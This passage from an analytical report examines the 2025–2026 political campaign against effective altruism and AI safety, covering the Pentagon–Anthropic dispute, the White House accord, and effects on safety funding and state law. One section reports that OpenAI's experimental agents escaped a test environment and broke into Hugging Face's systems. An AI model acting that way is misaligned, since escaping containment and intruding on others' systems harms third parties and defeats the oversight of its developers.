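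Regulatory capture, which Andreessen had named among his enemies two years earlier, means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In Sacks's version, a rich company asks for rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Suppose that compliance costs $5 million a year. A company with $7 billion in revenue, roughly Anthropic's annual rate at the time, would spend 0.07% of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The accusation is therefore plausible in principle, but it is a weaker fit for the California law that Anthropic had just supported. That law's heaviest duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so start-ups would not bear their cost. On the same assumptions, the smallest company covered would spend about 1% of its revenue, which is still a larger share than Anthropic's.

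Sacks had sold some of his AI holdings when he took the job, but that November The New York Times reported that he and his firm still had stakes in hundreds of technology companies with ties to AI. His spokesperson denied any conflict of interest, and the government's ethics lawyers had given him waivers.

Clark called the attack perplexing. A week after the attack, Dario Amodei published a longer response, saying that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril". He pointed out that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and would be foolish to harm its own customers. He cited a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and the company's praise for much of Trump's AI plan as examples of its agreement with the administration. Anthropic had opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate had also rejected it, by 99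 votes to 1. Amodei said he would prefer a single national standard and had supported California's law because Congress had not produced one.

Anthropic could have had a commercial motive even if it believed its own warnings. Sacks inferred that motive from the company's lobbying and its public statements about danger, but he produced no internal document or witness to show that its leaders did not mean what they said.

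## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in 2026

David Sacks did not mention effective altruism when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. By the following month, he was blaming the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion scheme by effective altruist billionaires, according to Fortune (2025). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that want strict rules for advanced AI, or a halt to it, and traced much of their money to a few donors. Her work does not show that these groups made the public distrustful, since people also worry about their jobs and their privacy. Sacks also named Sam Bankman-Fried as one of the funders, although Bankman-Fried had been in jail since 2023 and the managers of his bankrupt companies had been recovering his donations.

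For most of the next year, only one presidential adviser and some right-wing commentators made this complaint, until the Pentagon turned it into a slogan in September 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had already quarrelled with Anthropic that February. The department wanted a contract that put no restrictions on how the military used Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic insisted on barring the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human intervention.

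Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the phrase "defective altruism", which *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) describes as a crack at Anthropic. He also accused the company of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission", as quoted in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that can stop military contractors from using a company's products, and Anthropic sued.

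Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons can be justified without effective altruism. Americans of all parties object to mass surveillance on constitutional grounds, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Hegseth also had a reasonable argument that did not involve the movement, namely that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. By bringing in effective altruism, he made a disagreement over contract terms sound like a conflict with a sect.

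Some officials later put their grievances aside, but relations stayed poor. When Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and the president, White House officials advised against it. One explained that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the government to slow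 down automated AI development.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, two months before his shares vested. He wrote on X that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his post drew well over 100 million views. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on the benefits and dangers of AI. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026), he asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, an industry-wide agreement on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk broadly agreed with him.

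Some commentators thought that effective altruists had staged all this. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon's alarm did not come from his work, because he had feared AGI before he joined either company, and that he had timed his exit with help from a practised network. Goertzel, a long-standing advocate of building AGI and the cosmist in Gebru and Torres's list, granted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. If Goertzel is right about the history, newspapers were wrong to present Coxon as a convert. But someone who gives up shares because of a belief he has held for years is not obviously less sincere than a convert.

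*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the conservative student newspaper the Stanford Review, alleges a "premeditated effort" that exploited the Hugging Face break-in, the open letter and Coxon's resignation. Its evidence is mostly about the backgrounds of the letter's organisers. One has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. Another had given money to a political committee that Anthropic also supports through a group it funds. Two nonprofits did help to organise the letter, and campaigners of every kind plan their publicity. But the newspaper found no message or meeting in which anyone planned the alleged effort, and the organisers' friendships do not explain why 1,300 people signed. A failure at OpenAI, not effective altruists, caused the incident that prompted the bills in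 Congress.

### "The whole thing is a hoax"

Shares in chipmakers fell after Amodei's essay. On Monday 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not be taking over. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said, Scribner reported the next day. On Truth Social, his own network, Trump listed AI risk among supposed hoaxes, including climate change and the investigation of his links to Russia. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

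Trump did not blame effective altruism in these posts. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes one in which he said the doomsayers were working for people who did not have America's interests in mind, and that the public would soon find out who. By 15 September, however, the office of the Pentagon's chief technology officer had posted a picture of Trump on X with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism", and had promised that the country would "continue to be AI DOMINANT!"

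Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the fullest official explanation. He told Fox News that the call for a slowdown "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", but did not say what was dystopian about it. His department posted the clip under a heading about the movement's dangerous ideology. Sacks, a former AI czar who still advised the president, repeated his charge about the Doomer Industrial Complex and warned that its regulations would handicap the United States against other countries. He had elsewhere described the aim as "Global AI Governance", which he called a power grab by bureaucrats and globalist institutions.

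By 17 September there were enough posts for Semafor to treat them as a campaign. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Friendly news outlets took up the theme. The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult" and linked Amodei to it, and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". In May, Breitbart columnist John Nolte had already written that the real existential risk was effective altruism reaching its "sinister globalist goal". Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, reported for the Spanish news agency EFE that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the military software company Palantir, had compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

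Effective altruism was a convenient target because about 70% of its members lean left and some have argued for open borders. Forlini believes that opponents of regulation were using culture-war language to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before Congress could legislate in response. Futrelle thinks Trump was mainly worried about the stock market, which AI spending had been holding up. The timing supports both explanations. Officials had known about Anthropic's ties to the movement since at least February, but the slogans began in the two days after Amodei's essay upset investors.

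The administration also had a serious argument, that China would overtake the United States if only American companies slowed down. Amodei responded by calling for international cooperation, and on 23 September he and Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no company or state could manage the risks alone. Nobody had secured that cooperation, so officials had reason to doubt that a pause would work. That doubt applied no matter who proposed the pause, and calling the proposal dystopian did not strengthen it.

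### The memo about shrimp and families

In the week of the Security Council meeting, a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy and published an account of it on 24 September. A political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote the memo in the style of the files that campaigns compile on rival candidates.

The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. The adviser also listed abortion and veganism among the movement's offences, and mentioned Bankman-Fried. A section called "The Anthropic knot" named Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, along with his sister Daniela, whose husband, Holden Karnofsky, once ran Open Philanthropy.

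The family connection is real, but the memo overstates Dario Amodei's part. He has repeatedly denied being a member of the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the terminology, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps to write the principles that Anthropic trains Claude on, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These denials are also convenient for Anthropic, which was then about to sell shares to the public. The AFP report that Khaleej Times carried in November, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), is probably closest in calling Amodei a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it.

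The adviser did not connect Amodei to the items about animals, abortion or digital minds, and the document gives no reason to think that someone who wants slower AI development also ranks shrimp above families. One source close to the administration complained about policy, telling Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation" contrary to Trump's agenda.

Dislike of the movement extended beyond the president's circle. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company called effective altruists' beliefs crazy and dangerous, and their claims about AI safety "bullshit".

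### DataRepublican's map and the figure of 10¹⁴ lives

DataRepublican is the online name of an analyst known on the American right for tracing grants between charities and government. After Coxon's post, she announced a map of the effective altruism network, calling it her biggest project yet. The night before its release, she published an essay explaining why she made it.

According to DataRepublican, the idea grew out of a search on X. A commentator named Kevin Bass "followed the money" behind the calls for a slowdown and pointed to nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do. As others traced more grants, the label "effective altruism" kept turning up. This method finds real links, many of which the funders publish themselves. But it starts from people who want a slowdown and looks for their ties to one movement, so it can't show how much of the support for a slowdown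 the movement explains. That would also require counting the people who want a slowdown and have no such ties, and the effective altruists who don't want one. Torres's search for offensive remarks had the same weakness.

In the essay, DataRepublican argues that effective altruists depart from ordinary charity by counting animals and future people. As an example of counting future people, she says an unnamed effective altruist argued that every *year* spent without securing humanity's future forfeits 10¹⁴ potential lives.

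The number matches one in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, but there it is the loss per *second*. Bostrom supposed that each of the 10¹³ stars in the local supercluster could support 10¹⁰ biological humans who live for a century:

10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people = 10²³ people alive at once

10²³ lives ÷ (3.2 × 10⁹ seconds in a century) ≈ 3 × 10¹³ lives per second.

He rounds this to about 10¹⁴ in one passage and calls it "over ten trillion" in another. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the yearly loss is

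3 × 10¹³ × 3.2 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²¹ lives.

If Bostrom was her source, DataRepublican understated his figure by a factor of at least ten million. Correcting it from 10¹⁴ to 10²¹ hardly helps longtermists persuade sceptical readers, who will find the larger number stranger.

She makes a more important mistake about what causes the loss. Bostrom was counting the loss from delays in settling space, which on its own is a reason to hurry, so an accelerationist could quote the figure of 10¹⁴ more naturally than someone who wants a pause.

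DataRepublican interprets research by Rethink Priorities as giving one human the same "moral weight" as three chickens or 32 shrimp. The figures compare how intensely different animals might feel pleasure and pain, and do not imply that killing 32 shrimp is as bad as killing a person. She concedes that Rethink Priorities warned against treating them as ratios of absolute worth.

Her main objection is that effective altruists treat extinction as a negative infinity, so any chance of it above zero can justify almost anything. This is a fair criticism of fanaticism, a problem Beckstead had left unsolved in his dissertation, but it does not describe most of the people who were calling for a slowdown. Ord had put the risk from AI at one in ten this century, and members of Congress were reacting to an actual break-in.

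To show where conservatives might agree with effective altruists, she also asks whether it would be acceptable to alter viruses in a laboratory for a 70% chance of preventing the next swine flu, if there were a 1% risk that one escaped and killed 10 million people. She expects her readers to refuse, having lived through Covid-19. The expected loss is 1% of 10 million, or 100,000 deaths. The swine flu of 2009 killed about 280,000 people on a common estimate, so a 70% chance of preventing another like it would save about 196,000 lives on average. Expected value therefore favors the research, and readers who refuse are being more cautious about a small chance of disaster than expected value requires. Many people who want to slow AI reason the same way, and their reasoning doesn't depend on counting future people.

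DataRepublican ends by accusing the effective altruist of having "appointed himself the God in charge of the future" and quoting St Paul against doing evil so that good may come. Torres, who is at the opposite end of the political spectrum, had also argued that a small group's vision of the far future could be used to justify crimes in the present.

### A divided White House and the accord of 29 September

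While the Pentagon was posting slogans, some of the president's closest aides were trying to regulate AI. They had spent months preparing an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. In a last-minute call in May, Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap it, which left Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, unhappy. According to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, Bessent feared that AI-enabled cyberattacks could severely disrupt the nation's banks. Nobody has suggested that this concern came from effective altruism.

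The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says that Wiles and Bessent then met almost daily with other worried officials. They persuaded Trump to sign a more limited order, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined them in pressing for more oversight. They also wanted an industry-funded regulator, but Trump decided against it on the advice of Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Musk. Musk had endorsed Amodei's essay only days earlier, but his support for slowing AI evidently did not extend to enforcement.

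Outside the White House, Steve Bannon and other Trump loyalists wanted the government to approve powerful models before their release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces part of this campaign to Humans First, a group that grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety and had early funding from Open Philanthropy. Sacks believed effective altruists were using such groups as a front to turn the right against the industry. Kremer, a conservative organiser, told the newspaper that working with the left had been a great idea in theory but that the two sides "operate in completely different ways". The funding shows that effective altruists wanted conservative allies, but Bannon had distrusted large technology companies long before the grant.

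On 29 September, two weeks after calling AI risk a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

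| Scheme | Who would check the companies | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order planned for May | The government, by reviewing models | Trump scrapped it and later signed a more limited version |
| Industry-funded regulator | A body that the companies would pay for | Trump rejected it in September |
| Amodei's essay | Outside evaluators working inside the companies | Anthropic committed itself, and Altman said OpenAI would match it |
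| White House accord | The companies, with an external auditor | Six companies signed |

The accord's external auditor was a weaker form of something Amodei had asked for, and Anthropic signed the accord five days after Axios published a memo that portrayed him as a founder of a cult. The administration was therefore willing to accept some of the movement's supposed agenda when it had no legal force and carried Trump's name. Officials who truly thought the danger was a hoax would have had little use for auditors. The accord may also have been meant to head off legislation, as critics of self-regulation would suspect. That explanation fits better with Trump's rejection of the regulator.

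The new name also came from Trump. In September he asked his followers on X to choose a more flattering term than artificial intelligence, such as "Superior Intelligence" or "Extreme Intelligence", and promised to appoint an AI czar. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (October 2026).

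### Singer and The Economist respond

Peter Singer at first took the Pentagon's post for satire. In a Project Syndicate column, published in Mexico as *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He cited GiveWell, whose recommended charities expect to save more than 340,000 lives with the money it has directed to them. He put that money at $2.6 billion in the column and $1.4 billion in a later post, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). The smaller sum is about $4,100 per life, close to other estimates for bednets.

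Singer also cited the movement's own survey against the memo. Of about 1,850 effective altruists who answered in 2024, 61% would have spent the movement's resources on reducing the present suffering of people and animals, and 35% preferred longtermist causes, which then included AI safety. Putting hypothetical people ahead of the living was therefore a minority position among members, though Davis's count in Jacobin suggests that the largest donor allocated money differently. Singer added that people inside and outside the movement had since become more worried about AI.

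He is an odd target for a campaign against AI doom, since he has often complained that effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction. He wants controls on AI now because he thinks very bad outcomes short of extinction are no longer a distant prospect. He feared most that Trump would turn AI safety into a partisan issue, as he had done with climate change, and make international cooperation impossible.

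Singer's explanation of the attacks, that the administration doesn't understand the movement, is less convincing. The memo exaggerated, but a nationalist can understand effective altruism and still reject it. Singer has argued since 1972 that people's distance or nationality doesn't weaken their claim to help, and his followers mostly donate to countries like Malawi, where a dollar buys more than it does in the United States. Someone who thinks that governments and citizens owe more to their compatriots will call that putting foreigners first. But Singer was right to object that the memo quoted his most controversial opinions without giving his reasons or showing that they had influenced the movement.

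The Economist's editorial, which the Hindustan Times reprinted, called the administration's attacks "too crude" and credited effective altruists with predicting how fast AI would improve. It noted that many of the year's accidents resembled scenarios from the movement's blogs years before. It also made a criticism that the Pentagon had missed. Effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they thought that people who understood the dangers should be in control, but the rivalry between the companies probably sped up the technology they feared.

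The Economist's editorial takes its analogy for the danger from AI safety. Researchers worry that a powerful machine might pursue a single wrong objective, and The Economist worries that a small group of powerful people might do the same. It compares them with Lenin, who thought that intellectuals who had mastered Marxism knew the workers' interests better than the workers did. Any company building such a machine should take this warning seriously, whether or not its leaders have read any philosophy. The warning also supports the outside evaluators and binding rules that Amodei was asking for, and people who trusted only themselves with the technology would have little reason to ask for either.

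### The left against both sides

Trump's attack on effective altruism did not win it support from critics on the left. In The Nation on 23 September, Futrelle mocked the administration for adopting a conspiracy theory from the "fever swamps" of the right, but according to his article's subheading, the movement's excesses were far worse than doomerism. He described a philosophy that began by refining the moral logic of donations and became considerably stranger.

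An October essay in The New Republic called the quarrel a "blood feud" between effective altruists and the "techno-fascist right". It said the two groups overlap, since Musk and Peter Thiel have both funded parts of the effective altruism movement. The essay argued that effective altruism gives very rich people a moral excuse, because if returns are what count, they can treat a fortune as a step towards a better future and anyone in the way of it as an obstacle to the good.

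One of its examples is a programme that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners into work. A strict effective altruist would compare it with bednets, which cost $2 to $5 each and save a child for about every 600 distributed, or $1,200 to $3,000 per life. The weekly budget could therefore save three to eight children, and the essay concludes that the programme would look harmful as well as second-best. That conclusion does not follow, because if failing to buy bednets makes a charity harmful, it makes restaurants and opera tickets harmful too, and hardly any effective altruists think that. But the example shows why people who run such programmes find the movement insulting.

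Another example is harder to answer. A funder of cancer research who counts every patient equally will spend more on the cancers of old age than one who counts the years of life that treatment adds, which favours children. Both funders are impartial, but neither can choose between the two rules by calculation. Effective altruists have written a great deal about such choices. The essay argues that the choice is moral, and that people who present the result as a calculation may hide that choice from others or from themselves.

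The essay warns of "a chosen elite", DataRepublican warns of a small class that claims to see the future, and The Economist warns of a would-be central planner. The three would agree on little else. So in September the administration could draw on an existing suspicion of the movement, which much of the left had helped create, to oppose regulations that many on the left wanted.

Left-wing criticism continued into the winter. On 23 November, Jacobin ran an article on the movement's finances with a photograph of Caroline Ellison, Bankman-Fried's former colleague. The fundraising body Manifund had hired her for its administrative staff despite considerable uproar.

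### No official action found by December

By December 2026, no investigation, funding cut or contract decision against an effective altruist organisation was publicly known to have resulted from the September campaign. Some may have taken place without becoming public. For instance, American law forbids the Internal Revenue Service to disclose whom it is auditing, and officials can drop a grant applicant without telling anyone why.

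The only known contract measure against a company with close ties to effective altruism is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic after their dispute in February, about seven months before the slogans. Hegseth used the movement's name in that dispute, so the label and a penalty did occur together once. But the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing its terms, and it didn't need the label to do that.

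A memorandum that Trump issued after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in 2025 could plausibly affect the effective altruism movement. The memorandum, NSPM-7, treats "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism", among other views, as signs of political violence. FIRE's *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech* says that an IRS task force formed under the memorandum has at least four criminal investigations open and has referred tax-exempt groups for audit. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, does not know who the targets are. The cases it describes concern protests against immigration enforcement, and nothing connects them with effective altruism. Still, the Pentagon has set effective altruism against "Americanism", so a charity that follows the philosophy might reasonably ask its lawyers about the memorandum.

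Student journalists carried out the "investigations" that did appear in headlines. The Stanford Review published one article, and The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* accuses the movement of paying recent graduates to recruit undergraduates and of steering them towards jobs, including in government bodies that oversee AI. A private newspaper cannot subpoena anyone, but its articles can give officials a list of names.

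Some of the hostility may also have been paid for. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) reported that more than 80 influencers on X were likely paid over more than a year to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". One post that disclosed its sponsorship named Build American AI, a group connected to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, and most of the posts carried no disclosure, so payment for them is likely but unconfirmed. At least one influencer admitted to being paid, however, which makes this evidence more direct than the Stanford Review's evidence that a plan lay behind the slowdown letter.

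The government also had few easy ways to hurt the movement. Most effective altruist organisations rely on private donations, especially from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so cutting federal grants would hardly affect them. The government could threaten their tax status, their staff's visas or the contracts of companies where members work, but each would invite a lawsuit, whereas officials could easily attack them on X without that risk.

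Leaders of the movement were optimistic by then. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP "We're on an up right now" and cited attendance at a mid-October conference in New York. He thought people misunderstood the movement because its ideas were "just strange enough", and he wanted to explain them better. But he has an interest in sounding optimistic, and attendance at a conference of supporters is weak evidence of what legislators or officials think.

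Democrats won the midterm elections in November. According to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*, the newly elected Congress is wary of AI, and technology companies wonder whether they courted Trump too openly. That month Trump was still pressing for speed, and warned that the government would penalise companies that built their data centres abroad.

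## How much the backlash has harmed AI safety work

The backlash harmed AI safety work if that work would have gone better without it. Showing this requires evidence of how the field was doing before the attacks and where it was heading, evidence that it then did worse than expected, and a reason to attribute the difference to the attacks rather than to other events at the time.

Growth in AI safety funding does not show whether the backlash reduced it. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Suppose it would have committed $500 million in 2025 without the backlash. Then the backlash cost the field $149 million, even though Coefficient's commitments doubled that year. If Coefficient would have committed $351 million anyway, the backlash cost the field none of this funding. Coefficient's accounts would look the same in both cases.

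Two other events make the comparison harder. The collapse of FTX took away money that AI safety researchers were counting on, but fraud caused the collapse, and the money would have vanished without any backlash. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, giving donors, legislators and voters a reason to worry about AI that had nothing to do with any movement. The break-in pushed opinion in the opposite direction from the administration's campaign, so each may have hidden some of the other's effect.

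### Money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has supplied most of the money for AI safety. It granted $64.1 million for AI risk in 2021, according to the total used to score forecasters in Metaculus' *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021). Coefficient expects more than $1 billion for 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which also gives the figures for 2024 and 2025. The fullest list of other funders is in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (August 2026), a guide for applicants whose figures are partly best guesses.

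| Year | Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving | Other large funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $64 million | — |
| 2022 | — | FTX Future Fund, $20 million by mid-year |
| 2023 | About $46 million | Survival and Flourishing Fund, about $30 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | Longview Philanthropy, under $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | Longview, over $60 million; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $35 million; Macroscopic, $30 million |
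| 2026 (expected) | Over $1 billion | Longview, $350 million; OpenAI Foundation, $250 million; Macroscopic, $100 million; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $30 million |

Part of the jump after 2023 comes from counting more things, because from 2024 Coefficient's total includes security and "fieldbuilding", which means training and recruiting people. But its grants for technical research alone more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The bulletin's compiler estimated Longview's 2026 figure by doubling the six-month rise in its running total, from $89 million to $266 million. The figures for the nine funders with data for both 2025 and 2026 total about $540 million and $1.8 billion respectively, with some double counting where one of them gives through another.

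The only fall in Open Philanthropy's grants was between 2021 and 2023, when they dropped by more than a quarter. FTX failed during that period and the movement's reputation suffered, so the timing is consistent with the backlash having reduced funding. However, Open Philanthropy often committed several years of money at once, including $11 million to a Berkeley research centre in 2021, so comparisons between single years are unreliable. Its donors were also temporarily poorer because shares in Meta, the source of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022. Effective altruists disagree about what happened to funding. In the comments on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), one reader saw a steady decline in the movement's grants since FTX failed, while another thought that only global health grants had shrunk. A third found that grants for long-term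 risks were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, and grants for global health 9% lower.

Andreessen's manifesto and Politico's first reports on the Washington fellows both appeared in October 2023, and funding grew much faster after them than before. Some of the growth came from donors with no earlier commitment to defend, who could easily have given elsewhere to avoid controversy. In 2025, Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, more than double the previous year's total. That sum covers all of Coefficient's causes, though, and someone who funds malaria vaccines may not follow arguments about AI.

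Coefficient says it is growing rapidly because it thinks very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and because it expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants organisations ready to use it. Neither reason has much to do with politics. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Since August came before the Pentagon's slogans, the 2026 total is almost no evidence about the September campaign's effect. If the campaign frightened donors, the loss would begin to show in 2027.

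In one fairly clear case, hostility reduced funding. In June 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several unusual subjects, including the welfare of digital minds and wild animals. Moskovitz wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that "PR risk" was too narrow a name for his reasons, which included his limited time and energy. But unusual grants use up a donor's energy largely because people attack them, so hostility probably played a part. Few people would count either subject as AI safety, and Longview now runs a fund for digital minds.

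The field's income depends far more on AI companies' share prices than on opinions of effective altruism. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects fortunes made in AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Two months before Anthropic went public, Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked colleagues how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. He suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were also heavily exposed to such a fall. One colleague thought the chance was "not that low". Another replied that it might not matter much, because safety money would be worth less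 if AI had stalled.

The backlash has very probably not cut total funding for AI safety. It is much less certain whether funding would have grown even faster without the backlash, and the only evidence that it would have is that Good Ventures stopped funding a few small subjects.

### Law

Opponents attacked California's SB 1047 as an effective altruist project, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Later legislation is a reasonable test of whether that label did lasting damage. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on a better approach. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had been among the bill's best-known critics. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, used the group's report to write a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

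SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not punish employees who raise concerns. SB 53 leaves out three duties in SB 1047, which would have required a yearly audit and a way to shut a model down, and forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

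New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The legislature passed a strong version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after its sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is tighter than California's, but the largest fine for a first offence fell from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois legislators have also taken up the subject in SB 315.

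| Measure | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Requires safety plans, audits and a means of shutdown | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 813, California | Lets private bodies certify AI models and gives certified developers some protection from lawsuits | Stalled in the state senate in 2025 |
| SB 53, California | Requires published safety plans and incident reports | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
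| RAISE Act, New York | Requires safety plans and faster incident reports | Hochul signed it in December 2025 |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws | Stops states from regulating AI | The Senate removed it, 99 votes to 1, in July 2025 |
| Trump's order on state AI laws | Creates a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court | Trump signed it in December 2025 |
| Federal review of powerful models | Gives the government time to examine them | Trump scrapped it in May 2026 and later signed a weaker order |

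Both states passed laws against catastrophic risk within fifteen months of Newsom's veto, though both laws were weaker than their supporters had first wanted. The companies that would have to obey them had lobbied to weaken them, as companies do with laws on every subject. SB 813 is not clearly a defeat for AI safety, because people who wanted stricter rules objected to its protection from lawsuits.

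Congress, by contrast, had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk by the autumn of 2026, and Republicans had put more effort into stopping the states from regulating AI. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports that after the Senate rejected the ten-year ban, the Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner proposed a temporary one. It also describes a poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a group that opposes such bans, in which 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said a vote for one would count against a Democrat in Congress. Trump then signed his order.

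The order criticized one state law in particular, Colorado's act against algorithmic discrimination. That law addresses the concerns of AI ethics researchers, and effective altruists had little to do with it. This suggests that the administration would have opposed state regulation of AI even if effective altruism had never existed.

Hostility to the movement more plausibly made a difference in 2026. In May, David Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap the review of models. Six months earlier, Sacks had begun to blame effective altruist billionaires for the public's distrust of AI. If he believed this, it may have hardened his opposition to the review, but his objections about start-ups and competition with China did not depend on it. In September, Trump rejected an industry-funded regulator after advice from technology executives whose businesses gain from fast development.

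Both tone and law have changed abroad. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June. The European Union's obligations for makers of general-purpose models took effect that August, but the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI after complaints about cost and competitiveness. These decisions show that governments had tired of the word "safety" well before the Pentagon wrote its slogan. European officials were worried about growth, and effective altruism hardly came up in their debate.

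Judging by the two laws, the backlash has probably done little harm to state legislation, though confidence in this is moderate. It may have done some harm in Washington by giving officials a way to dismiss proposals without discussing them, but confidence in this is low because those officials had other reasons to reject the same proposals.

### Public opinion

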